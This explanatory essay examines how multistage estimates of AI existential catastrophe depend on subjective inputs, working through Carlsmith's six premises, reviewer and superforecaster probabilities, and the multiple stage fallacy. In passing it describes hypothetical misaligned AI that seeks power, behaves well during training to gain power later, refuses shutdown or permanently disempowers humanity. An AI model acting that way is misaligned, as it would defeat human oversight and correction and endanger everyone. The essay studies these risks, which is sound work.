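# How Multistage Estimates of AI Catastrophe Depend on Subjective Inputs

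## How a catastrophe probability is built from stages

To make a multistage estimate of AI catastrophe, a person divides the path to the catastrophe into a series of events, judges how likely each event is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use much the same arithmetic to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown or the loss of a spacecraft, but they can take some inputs from records of how often pumps and valves fail. No such records exist for the loss of human control over AI, so almost every input is a personal judgement.

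In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six judgements of this kind and arrived at roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His estimate is useful to examine because he published every number with his reasons for it.

### Subjective and conditional probability

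A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, whereas a frequency comes from counting past cases. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) answers a questionnaire that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The questionnaire's instructions explain subjective probability with a choice between two lotteries. Someone who thinks Kanye West has a less than 10% chance of being the next president would prefer a lottery that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 to a lottery that pays $10,000 if West is elected. By the same test, a person gives a claim a 65% probability if they would be equally happy to win a prize if the claim is true or if a twenty-sided die shows 13 or less.

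The test defines what the number means but doesn't make it accurate. Two people can read the same evidence, make every such choice consistently, and still arrive at probabilities of 20% and 70%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. P(B given A) is the share of the cases with A in which B happens too. The chain rule is the theorem that joins such probabilities together. For three events it runs:

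P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a traveller has to change trains in the evening and could be stranded overnight. There is a 30% chance that the first train runs late. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the traveller misses the connection. If both happen, there is a 20% chance that no other train leaves that night. The chance that all three happen is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03, or 3%.

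The chain rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, provided that each probability takes the earlier events as having happened. Suppose the traveller misses the connection on 50% of evenings when the first train is late but only 3% of evenings when it is punctual, which comes to about 17% of all evenings. Multiplying the 30% chance of a late train by 17% instead of 50% would put the chance of a late train and a missed connection at 5%, when it is really 15%. Critics of a multistage estimate therefore have reason to dispute the probabilities used in it, but not the chain rule itself.

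Dividing an estimate into stages makes it easier to examine than a single probability for the whole, such as 5%. The estimator has to give a reason for each stage's probability, and a critic can accept five of them and dispute the sixth. Aschenbrenner, for instance, could report that his two main disagreements with Carlsmith concerned whether humans would correct misbehaving systems and whether losing control would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith defends using numbers at all on similar grounds. He says they convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" does, and make disagreement more productive. He adds that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few stages, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

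### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns a particular kind of machine, which he calls an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". It has three properties.

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
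- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a planner in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it does so to further an objective of its own. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for capability. He does not require "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", and he accepts that some systems above the bar might pose little threat. The low bar makes the first stage easier to satisfy but some of the later stages harder.

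The worry is that problems with such systems' objectives would lead them to seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and that people would lose control of them. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones. Other writers on multistage models would call each premise a stage and the probability he assigns to it a stage probability.

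| Stage | What has to happen by 2070, given the stages above | Stage probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed prove much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
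| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith argues less for his 65% timelines estimate than for his other numbers. He relies on other people's forecasts, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070, and he invites readers to substitute their own figure.

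He uses "incentives" to mean more than a demand for APS systems themselves. If customers want tables and a carpenter knows how to make only flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive to make flammable tables. Similarly, developers might want only the useful work and find that planning and strategic awareness come with it. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems, which do not plan in the relevant sense, could do the work just as well.

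The alignment difficulty stage has a probability of 40%. One reason for a higher figure is that developers who select systems by measurable behaviour do not directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. Reasons for a lower figure are that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove a lot of it, ordinary testing might expose many of the remaining problems, and fear of liability or public backlash might keep developers from releasing systems they have doubts about.

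The estimate for high-impact failures rises back to 65% because it is conditional on the first three premises. If those hold, developers are probably building systems that would misbehave and that somebody is tempted to release anyway. Such failures can still be unlikely overall, since the product at that row of the table is 13.5%. The estimate for disempowerment then falls to 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing control. Carlsmith admits that he had not thought much about the final 95%.

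The layout did help people locate a disagreement. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a LessWrong post about the report, a commenter named Daniel multiplied only the probabilities of the three middle premises (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40) and got about 10%. He read this as 90% confidence that people would solve the alignment problem in time, in worlds where the problem is real. Carlsmith replied by breaking the disagreement into smaller parts. He was less convinced than Daniel that alignment is hard in absolute terms, that misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy, and that the arrival of APS systems by 2035 would imply a very rapid climb to far greater capabilities. He was also more optimistic about humanity's ability to prevent failures large enough to disempower everyone.

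Daniel's second objection used a shorter chain. If there is at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they arrive, the risk is already at least 5%, with 35 years of the forecast period left. Carlsmith rejected the 50%. Neither had data that could settle the point, but both knew which number they disagreed about.

### How stable the 5% is

Carlsmith describes his estimate as "highly-unstable" and wants readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. The product ranged from about 0.1% with low-end values for the premises to about 40% with high-end values. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

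Moderate inputs can produce a range this wide. Six stages at 32% each multiply to about 0.1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%. Someone who is fairly confident about every stage therefore ends up with an estimate several hundred times higher than that of someone who is moderately doubtful about every stage.

Changing the probability of one stage changes the total by the same proportion, so a ten-point increase has a larger effect on a stage that starts low. Raising the alignment difficulty stage from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, to 6.4%, while raising the timelines stage from 65% to 75% increases it only to 5.9%.

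The 5.1% is also a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind, because it leaves out some ways that one could happen. Misaligned systems that never looked attractive to deploy might escape by accident. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for all such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". He excludes catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking by AI, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The estimate also covers only the period up to 2070, and a later date would raise it.

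In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall probability had risen above 10%. He gave no new stage probabilities, so readers cannot tell which judgement changed. Raising the probability for either timelines or high-impact failures to 100% would lift the original product only to 7.9%. If a change to one premise explains the whole increase, that premise must be alignment difficulty or disempowerment, and its probability must have risen from 40% to at least 78%. Smaller changes to several premises could also explain the increase, as could a larger allowance for scenarios outside the premises.

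Carlsmith keeps the figure of "greater than 10%" in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post that introduces a condensed text for an Oxford University Press collection. In the summary he quotes there, he describes the later stages in words, calling it "plausible" that misaligned systems will end up deployed to catastrophic effect and "plausible" that efforts to contain the problem will fail. Two stages at 30% multiply to 9%, and two at 70% multiply to 49%. "Plausible" could describe either pair, which is a fair reason to write down the numbers, even if they are shaky.

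### Where judgement enters

The stage probabilities are the most visible judgements in a model like this, but not the only ones. The reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited assigned widely different probabilities to the same six premises.

The author of an estimate also has to choose its stages. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He could as easily have used a dozen premises, and he acknowledges the worry that longer lists tend to lower the estimate. The three-premise result is close to that of his six-premise version, but he had worked with the longer version for a long time before he wrote the shorter one, and he does not think the comparison does much to rule out bias.

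The model also omits some routes to the outcome. The traveller's 3% covers only evenings when the first train is late, so it leaves out those when the train is on time but the traveller misses the connection while in the station café. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two is his guess at the probability of catastrophe by routes that his own model omits.

The links between stages also require judgement. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is meant to be his probability given that all four earlier premises are true, including the trillion dollars of damage. To estimate it, he has to imagine that world and consider what else would probably be true of it. He concedes that this is difficult, and that someone who does it badly will treat the premises as less connected than they are.

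Finally, someone has to decide how to summarise uncertain or conflicting inputs. One person may hold a range of values for a stage, and several people may disagree, yet the published result is usually a single percentage. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of these models, Bates argues that the spread of risk around the central estimates matters at least as much as the estimates themselves. Carlsmith's abstract gave a figure of 5%, although his inputs allowed anything from 0.1% to 40%.

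## Where the stage probabilities come from and how far they differ

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises, and twelve of them let him publish their answers, nearly all of which date from 2021 and 2022. The twelve included the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Ben Levinstein, several people who work on AI risk or forecasting, among them Ben Garfinkel, Neel Nanda, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, as well as Aschenbrenner and two anonymous reviewers. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave probabilities for the three-premise version, which has no separate stage for incentives and combines the last three stages into one. Reviewers were asked only for "a loose sense" of how far they believed the claims, and were warned that the claims were imprecise.

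| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | No good case that AI systems would tend to seek power |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Power-seeking may be easy to train away |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Rival powers would keep a rogue system in check |
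| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | APS systems are a long way off |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Early accidents would prompt a correction |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | People would probably avoid the largest failures |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Developers' biases matter as well as their interests |
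| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Much depends on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Many separate developers would all have to avoid disaster |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | APS systems are near and society would respond badly |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | above 77% | APS systems are near and society would respond incompetently |

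The table leaves out the second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist who gave no figure for alignment difficulty but put the total below 0.001%.

Two stages account for most of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the table. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about two million times the product of Thorstad's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 750 to that ratio and disempowerment a factor of 190, while the other four stages together contribute a factor of only about 14. The remaining reviewers disagree most about timelines (10% to 90%) and high-impact failures (10% to 95%).

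People can reach the same total with opposite opinions about the stages, and averaging their totals hides the disagreement. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be possible by 2070 but thinks enormous damage is almost certain if developers build misaligned ones. The engineer is confident that the systems will be possible and that aligning them will be hard, but gives large failures only a 10% chance.

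The median of the twelve totals is a little under 3%. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the median isn't an estimate of what experts in general believe. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own figure, because he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, and most of them became his friends and colleagues because they were already concerned about the subject. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but only "hazily".

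The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's probabilities before they gave their own. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner matched him on three consecutive stages. They may have agreed with him, or his figures may have influenced theirs. Rohin Shah filled in the six numbers for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's and got an overall estimate of 3%. He later moved to about 4% after deciding that his probability for high-impact failures was too low. This is some reassurance about that influence, but Shah is one person from the same research community.

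Even the format of the question can affect the estimates. A reader's comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about a forecasting tournament, notes that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. People given a percentage scale may look for an answer between 1 and 99. The commenter wondered whether experts and superforecasters would show the same effect. If they do, it would be relevant to the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, who answered in percentages at every stage.

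### When the product and the belief disagree

The "Overall" column mixes products of the stage probabilities with direct estimates of the total risk. Garfinkel reported the product of his stages. Lifland showed the multiplication and added that he would put the probability of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35–40%. Kokotajlo gave 65%, although his stages multiply to about 44%. In a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because he thought that splitting the path into stages had lowered the result.

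If 65% and 44% both describe the chance that all six premises hold, they contradict each other, and at least one of Kokotajlo's stage probabilities is too low by his own judgment. To reach 65% with timelines left at 77%, his other five answers would need to average about 97% instead of 89%, which means removing about two-thirds of his doubt about each stage. Part of the gap might come from catastrophes outside the six premises, which the questionnaire excluded but a person stating an overall belief may include.

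Garfinkel's estimate, at the low end, also surprised him. It was 0.4%, and he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the number of stages had biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does require that many things to happen.

Garfinkel's stage probabilities multiply to 0.4%, which conflicts with his overall guess of a couple of percent. The chain rule does not determine which figure he should revise. He gave reasons for each stage probability but none for the guess. However, modest changes to three of the stage probabilities would nearly close the gap. If he put alignment difficulty at 25%, high-impact failures at 75% and disempowerment at 50%, his total would be 1.7%. His review is not precise enough to rule out those figures.

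### The superforecasters

Most of the invited reviewers had thought about AI risk before, but few had a published record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters have such a record, because organisers select them for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a group of superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report.

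The project ran in 2022 and 2023. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report and made their first forecasts independently. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added forecasts. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of each forecaster's latest forecast on each question.

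| Stage | Carlsmith | Superforecaster median | Superforecasters relative to Carlsmith | Carlsmith's total with only this stage changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times higher | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 times higher | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 times lower | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 times lower | 0.6% |
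| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 times lower | 2.2% |

The superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%. Their six stage medians, however, multiply to about 0.2%.

The product of the stage medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people judge two stages. Ana answers 90% and 20%, Ben answers 20% and 90%, and Cleo answers 20% both times. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and 20% × 20% is 4%. If Cleo had answered 90% both times, the stage medians would multiply to 81%, while the median product would still be 18%. Because the median can come from a different person at each stage, multiplying the medians may produce a number that no forecaster would endorse.

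The gap could also have the same cause as Garfinkel's surprise. The superforecasters estimated the whole argument as well as its stages, and some may have believed in a higher total than their own stages implied. The medians alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, 1% is the better summary of what the group believed about the whole argument, and the 0.2% is useful mainly for finding where the group disagrees with Carlsmith.

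The superforecasters in the same project gave a much higher figure when asked a different question. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. For a rough comparison, dividing their 1% by the 80% for timelines gives about a 1.3% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become possible. The 6% is nearly five times as high.

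Several differences between the questions push in that direction. The later date allows 130 more years for something to go wrong. The technology also changes. The group gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and APS systems 80%, so it evidently thought AGI was harder to build, and worlds that contain AGI may be more dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible, but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. A catastrophe from "out-of-control AGI" also need not satisfy each of his premises, such as the trillion dollars of damage. Because all of these things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the two answers how much each contributed.

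Other exercises have found superforecasters less worried than specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the organisers chose these people for their disagreement, the ratio of more than 150 is little evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters usually are.

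Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little after the Good Judgment project. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their probabilities alone, because the questions were much longer-range than those on which they had earned their reputation. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to everyone else in the reviewers' table.

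### Changing one stage at a time

The total is proportional to each stage probability, so comparing two estimates stage by stage easily shows where they diverge. The superforecasters' medians for the first three stages multiply to 42%, about twice the 21% from Carlsmith's answers. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about 50 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%. Disempowerment alone accounts for a factor of eight of that 50-fold difference.

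The superforecasters were more willing than Carlsmith to accept his first three premises but more sceptical of the later ones, especially the claim that a trillion-dollar failure could escalate into a permanent loss of human control.

Revising a single stage probability can lower Carlsmith's total far more than it can raise it. Because no probability can exceed 100%, one revision can multiply the total by at most 2.5, and only if either alignment difficulty or disempowerment is set to 100%. Reductions have no such limit. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1%, while keeping his other five answers, divides the total by 400, to about 0.013%.

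For that reason a very low stage probability needs a stronger defence than a very high one. A commenter on the published reviews pointed out that giving a stage 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody would think especially reckless. Another reader defended extreme probabilities in principle, arguing that the future could go in millions of distinct ways and most of them must be very improbable. Both points are right, but the second only shows that some claims deserve 0.1%, and a reviewer still has to explain why alignment difficulty does.

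This kind of calculation treats each of a person's answers as if it could change without the others. Someone who came to think alignment was much harder would probably also raise their estimate for high-impact failures, so a change of mind can shift the total more than changing one stage alone would.

### Which stages have data behind them

The stages that separate the superforecasters most from Carlsmith are also among those with the least data behind them.

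Timelines have the most evidence behind them. Forecasters can consult records of how much computation developers have used to train their models and how performance has risen with it. But they need a further judgement to get from a trend in test scores to a date for APS systems. When Kokotajlo and Carlsmith argued about this under the published reviews, they agreed that larger language models would probably keep improving along the existing trend for some time. Kokotajlo nevertheless gave APS systems about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and Carlsmith about 20%, because they disagreed about what a model further along the trend would be able to do. Such a model might predict text as well as a human and excel at multiple-choice tests without being an APS system.

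What developers build and what customers pay for provide evidence about incentives, but how that evidence counts depends on definitions, and the reviewers did not all use the same ones. Garfinkel considers a system to be planning when it uses simulations to improve its behaviour without new experience. By that definition, AlphaGo plans when it searches through possible continuations of a game, but not when a trained network picks a move directly. Carlsmith considers a system to be planning if it chooses its actions by modelling their effects, which a fixed network could in principle do. One superforecaster also gave two sets of forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because counting both was distorting the median.

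Experiments can provide evidence about parts of alignment difficulty. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) discusses Carlsmith's premises alongside related claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. Researchers can look for such behaviour in present-day systems. But Carlsmith's stage compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build, and finding the behaviour today does not measure that difference for systems that developers might build decades later.

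Reviewers filled the gap with analogies. Garfinkel observed that it would be easy to make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but that no sensible way of making trousers would produce an explosion by accident, whereas aeroplanes do crash by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that tries to kill everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing aeroplane.

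Garfinkel also imagined a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Almost any goal concerning the car's movements requires the engine to be on, but a trainer can easily teach the car to keep it off by penalising it for starting the engine. Adding thousands more speeds makes a running engine useful for many more goals but does not make the training any harder. Garfinkel inferred that the usefulness of power for most goals does not by itself make power-seeking hard to train away. Carlsmith answered that an APS system, unlike the car, might work out that behaving well during training would help it gain power later. Training would then reward the good behaviour without changing the objective behind it.

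This dispute concerns instrumental convergence, the thesis that a wide range of goals would give a capable agent reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument. If he is right, a reviewer has good reason not to give alignment difficulty a high probability. That alone would not justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because showing that the arguments for a claim fail does not show that the claim is almost certainly false.

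There are no past high-impact failures of the right kind to count, and Garfinkel found it hard even to picture one. A trillion dollars of damage might mean wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak or a policy that slows economic growth. Some of these would suggest that a system was close to taking control and others would not, so he would have preferred to skip the stage and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. Two reviewers who both write 50% may have quite different disasters in mind, and so start the next stage from different assumptions.

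The probability of disempowerment rests on judgement alone, and much depends on which comparison a reviewer finds apt. Aschenbrenner, who gave this stage 20%, compared a misaligned AI to China and Amazon, which he saw as powerful agents whose aims conflict with those of most other people but which rivals and institutions hold in check. He expected a misaligned AI to be held in check too, especially since governments could seize shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres. Carlsmith, who gave it 40%, compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which have no say in the outcome of human competition, even though that competition is fierce and no single human has conquered the world. There has been no contest between humanity and more capable machines that could show which comparison is closer.

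The final stage depends largely on values, because two people could agree on everything the AI systems would do and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner put catastrophe at 50% because he expected the aims of uncorrected systems to be only subtly wrong, and possibly better than human ones. Garfinkel, who put it at 75%, imagined something like a benign dictator that cares about human welfare but refuses to be switched off. Carlsmith considers the question more ethics than forecasting, which made him even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' 40%.

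## The argument that many stages push the answer too low

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo both suspected that dividing the path into stages had lowered their own answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had already named the suspected effect in 2016. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a forecaster who lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability and multiplies them, which makes the event look far less likely than it is. Its main example is a forecast about Donald Trump.

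### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor-in-chief of the news site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and assumed a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying these chances gives 1.6%, which he rounded up. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces his explanation.

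By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. He still had to collect the remaining delegates and win the party convention. By Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of doing both was 50% × 50%, or 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on events by trading contracts, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky inferred that Silver should have given the last two stages something like 90% and 80%.

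Trump's eventual victory is only weak evidence against the 2%, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The market price is stronger evidence. Silver's 50% for the fifth stage was supposed to assume that Trump had already passed the first four. By then he would no longer have looked much like Herman Cain or Michele Bachmann, the weak candidates to whom FiveThirtyEight had first compared him (Morris 2016). Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring. The comparison with the market isn't exact, because traders knew how Trump had passed the four stages, not just that he had. But that extra knowledge would have to be remarkably informative to explain the whole gap between 25% and 74%.

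Silver later agreed that his estimate was too low. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his admission that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. The MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes another passage, in which he says that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. A small change to his inputs would have produced a figure in that range, since six stages at 70% each multiply to about 12%.

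### How the product shrinks

Yudkowsky attributes the error mainly to bad conditioning, in which forecasters estimate the probability of each stage without fully assuming that the earlier stages have happened, then multiply the results. He adds that people can know they should make this assumption and still fail to, because they revise their opinions much less when they suppose a surprising success than when they see one.

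He also thinks people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale to those near 100%. Readers who have learned about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially prone to this. A forecaster who gave Trump 90% for the delegates and then 80% for the convention would have sounded reckless without a market price to cite. Anyone who wants a low answer also has an incentive to add more stages.

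Finally, the event may be able to happen in other ways that don't require every stage on the list. Multiplying the stage probabilities then underestimates the probability of the event, even if each stage probability is right. Yudkowsky did not think this had much effect on Silver's forecast, though he had often seen the problem elsewhere.

The preference for middling numbers is the easiest of these faults to quantify. The table shows the product when a forecaster assigns the same probability to every stage.

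| Number of stages | 50% at each stage | 80% at each stage | 90% at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7% | 28% |

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's figure at every stage is a fifth too low, such as 72% instead of 90%, or 40% instead of 50%. The product will be about half of what it should be after three stages and about a quarter after six, whatever the right answer is.

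The chain rule works for any number of stages, but the stage probabilities must rise as stages are added to keep the overall probability the same. If someone gives an event a 50% chance and then splits it into two equally likely stages, consistency requires about 71% for each, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50. With six equally likely stages, it requires about 89% for each. The answer comes out too low if people choose stage probabilities that look reasonable without adjusting them for the number of stages.

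### Soares's test

Soares made this argument against Carlsmith's model in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of *n* stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that the report's probabilities came mostly from its format.

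Carlsmith's own numbers do not fit that explanation very well. If he had drifted towards 50% at every stage, his three-premise estimate should have been about eight times as high as his six-premise one. They were 4.6% and 5.1%, respectively. If the stages in each version were equally likely, those totals would require 36% at each of three stages and 61% at each of six, so his stage probabilities did rise as the list grew, as they should. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because he already knew the longer version well.

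Soares then tried the experiment on himself. His probabilities for the three premises had multiplied to 77%. He guessed that six premises would produce a lower answer, then chose a probability for each off the cuff, rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Part of the argument | Three-premise version | Six-premise version |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85% | 85% |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 95% | 100% × 90% = 90% |
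| Failures, disempowerment and catastrophe | 95% | 95% × 95% × 100% = 90% |
| Total | 77% | 69% |

Soares's answer to much the same question was eight percentage points lower when he split it into more stages. He took the difference as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy even while thinking about it, and said his real probability was higher than either total.

The test is limited because Soares ran it only on himself, once, and had predicted the result beforehand. Some of the drop may also come from rounding. To split 95% into two equal stages, he would have needed about 97.5% for each, but five-point steps allowed only 95% or 100%. The drop was also small, since the longer list lowered his estimate by only about a tenth. A bias of that size would not explain why Carlsmith's answer was 5% and Soares's was 77%, and Soares himself thought a gap that wide implied that they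 also disagreed significantly about AI.

His argument about the later stages is more interesting than the test. He says the future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance do happen, the reasoning behind them was probably at least partly right, and the remaining stages deserve much more confidence. A forecaster should then give those stages probabilities so close to 100% that a critic could not drive the total down by splitting them again.

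Carlsmith agreed, and wanted to think more about what could play that role. His candidates were very rapid progress in AI, a generally incompetent response from civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. He also accepted a particular instance. He had been considering changing his probability for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might also be worlds of total disempowerment more often than his 40% allowed.

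### When the event really needs many things

Carlsmith did not accept that a long list of stages is suspect in itself. His counterexample is a prediction that on the next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. This requires several unlikely events, and the right way to evaluate it is to separate them and multiply their probabilities. Someone who went by an overall impression instead would be more likely to overestimate it. Many predictions about technology are also conjunctions, though less obviously. A detailed story about how an invention will develop over the next five years combines several claims, even if it reads as one.

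On this view, a good formulation makes an argument look as conjunctive as it is and no more. Carlsmith thought that three premises were close to the minimum for his own argument: AI of the relevant kind arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to align it. Reasonable people can be uncertain about each of these for largely separate reasons, so he did not think anyone could fairly call the three-premise version padded.

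He also suggested identifying whatever links correlated stages and making it a premise. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was, and then estimate his chances of nomination both if he was and if he wasn't.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could have changed Silver's forecast. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 40%. His overall chance of surviving any one stage, taken separately, is then 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of surviving all six is 11% instead of 1.6%, and if he survives the first four, his chance of surviving the last two is 72%. Silver's answer could therefore have been about seven times too low even if his probability for each stage,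 taken separately, was right.

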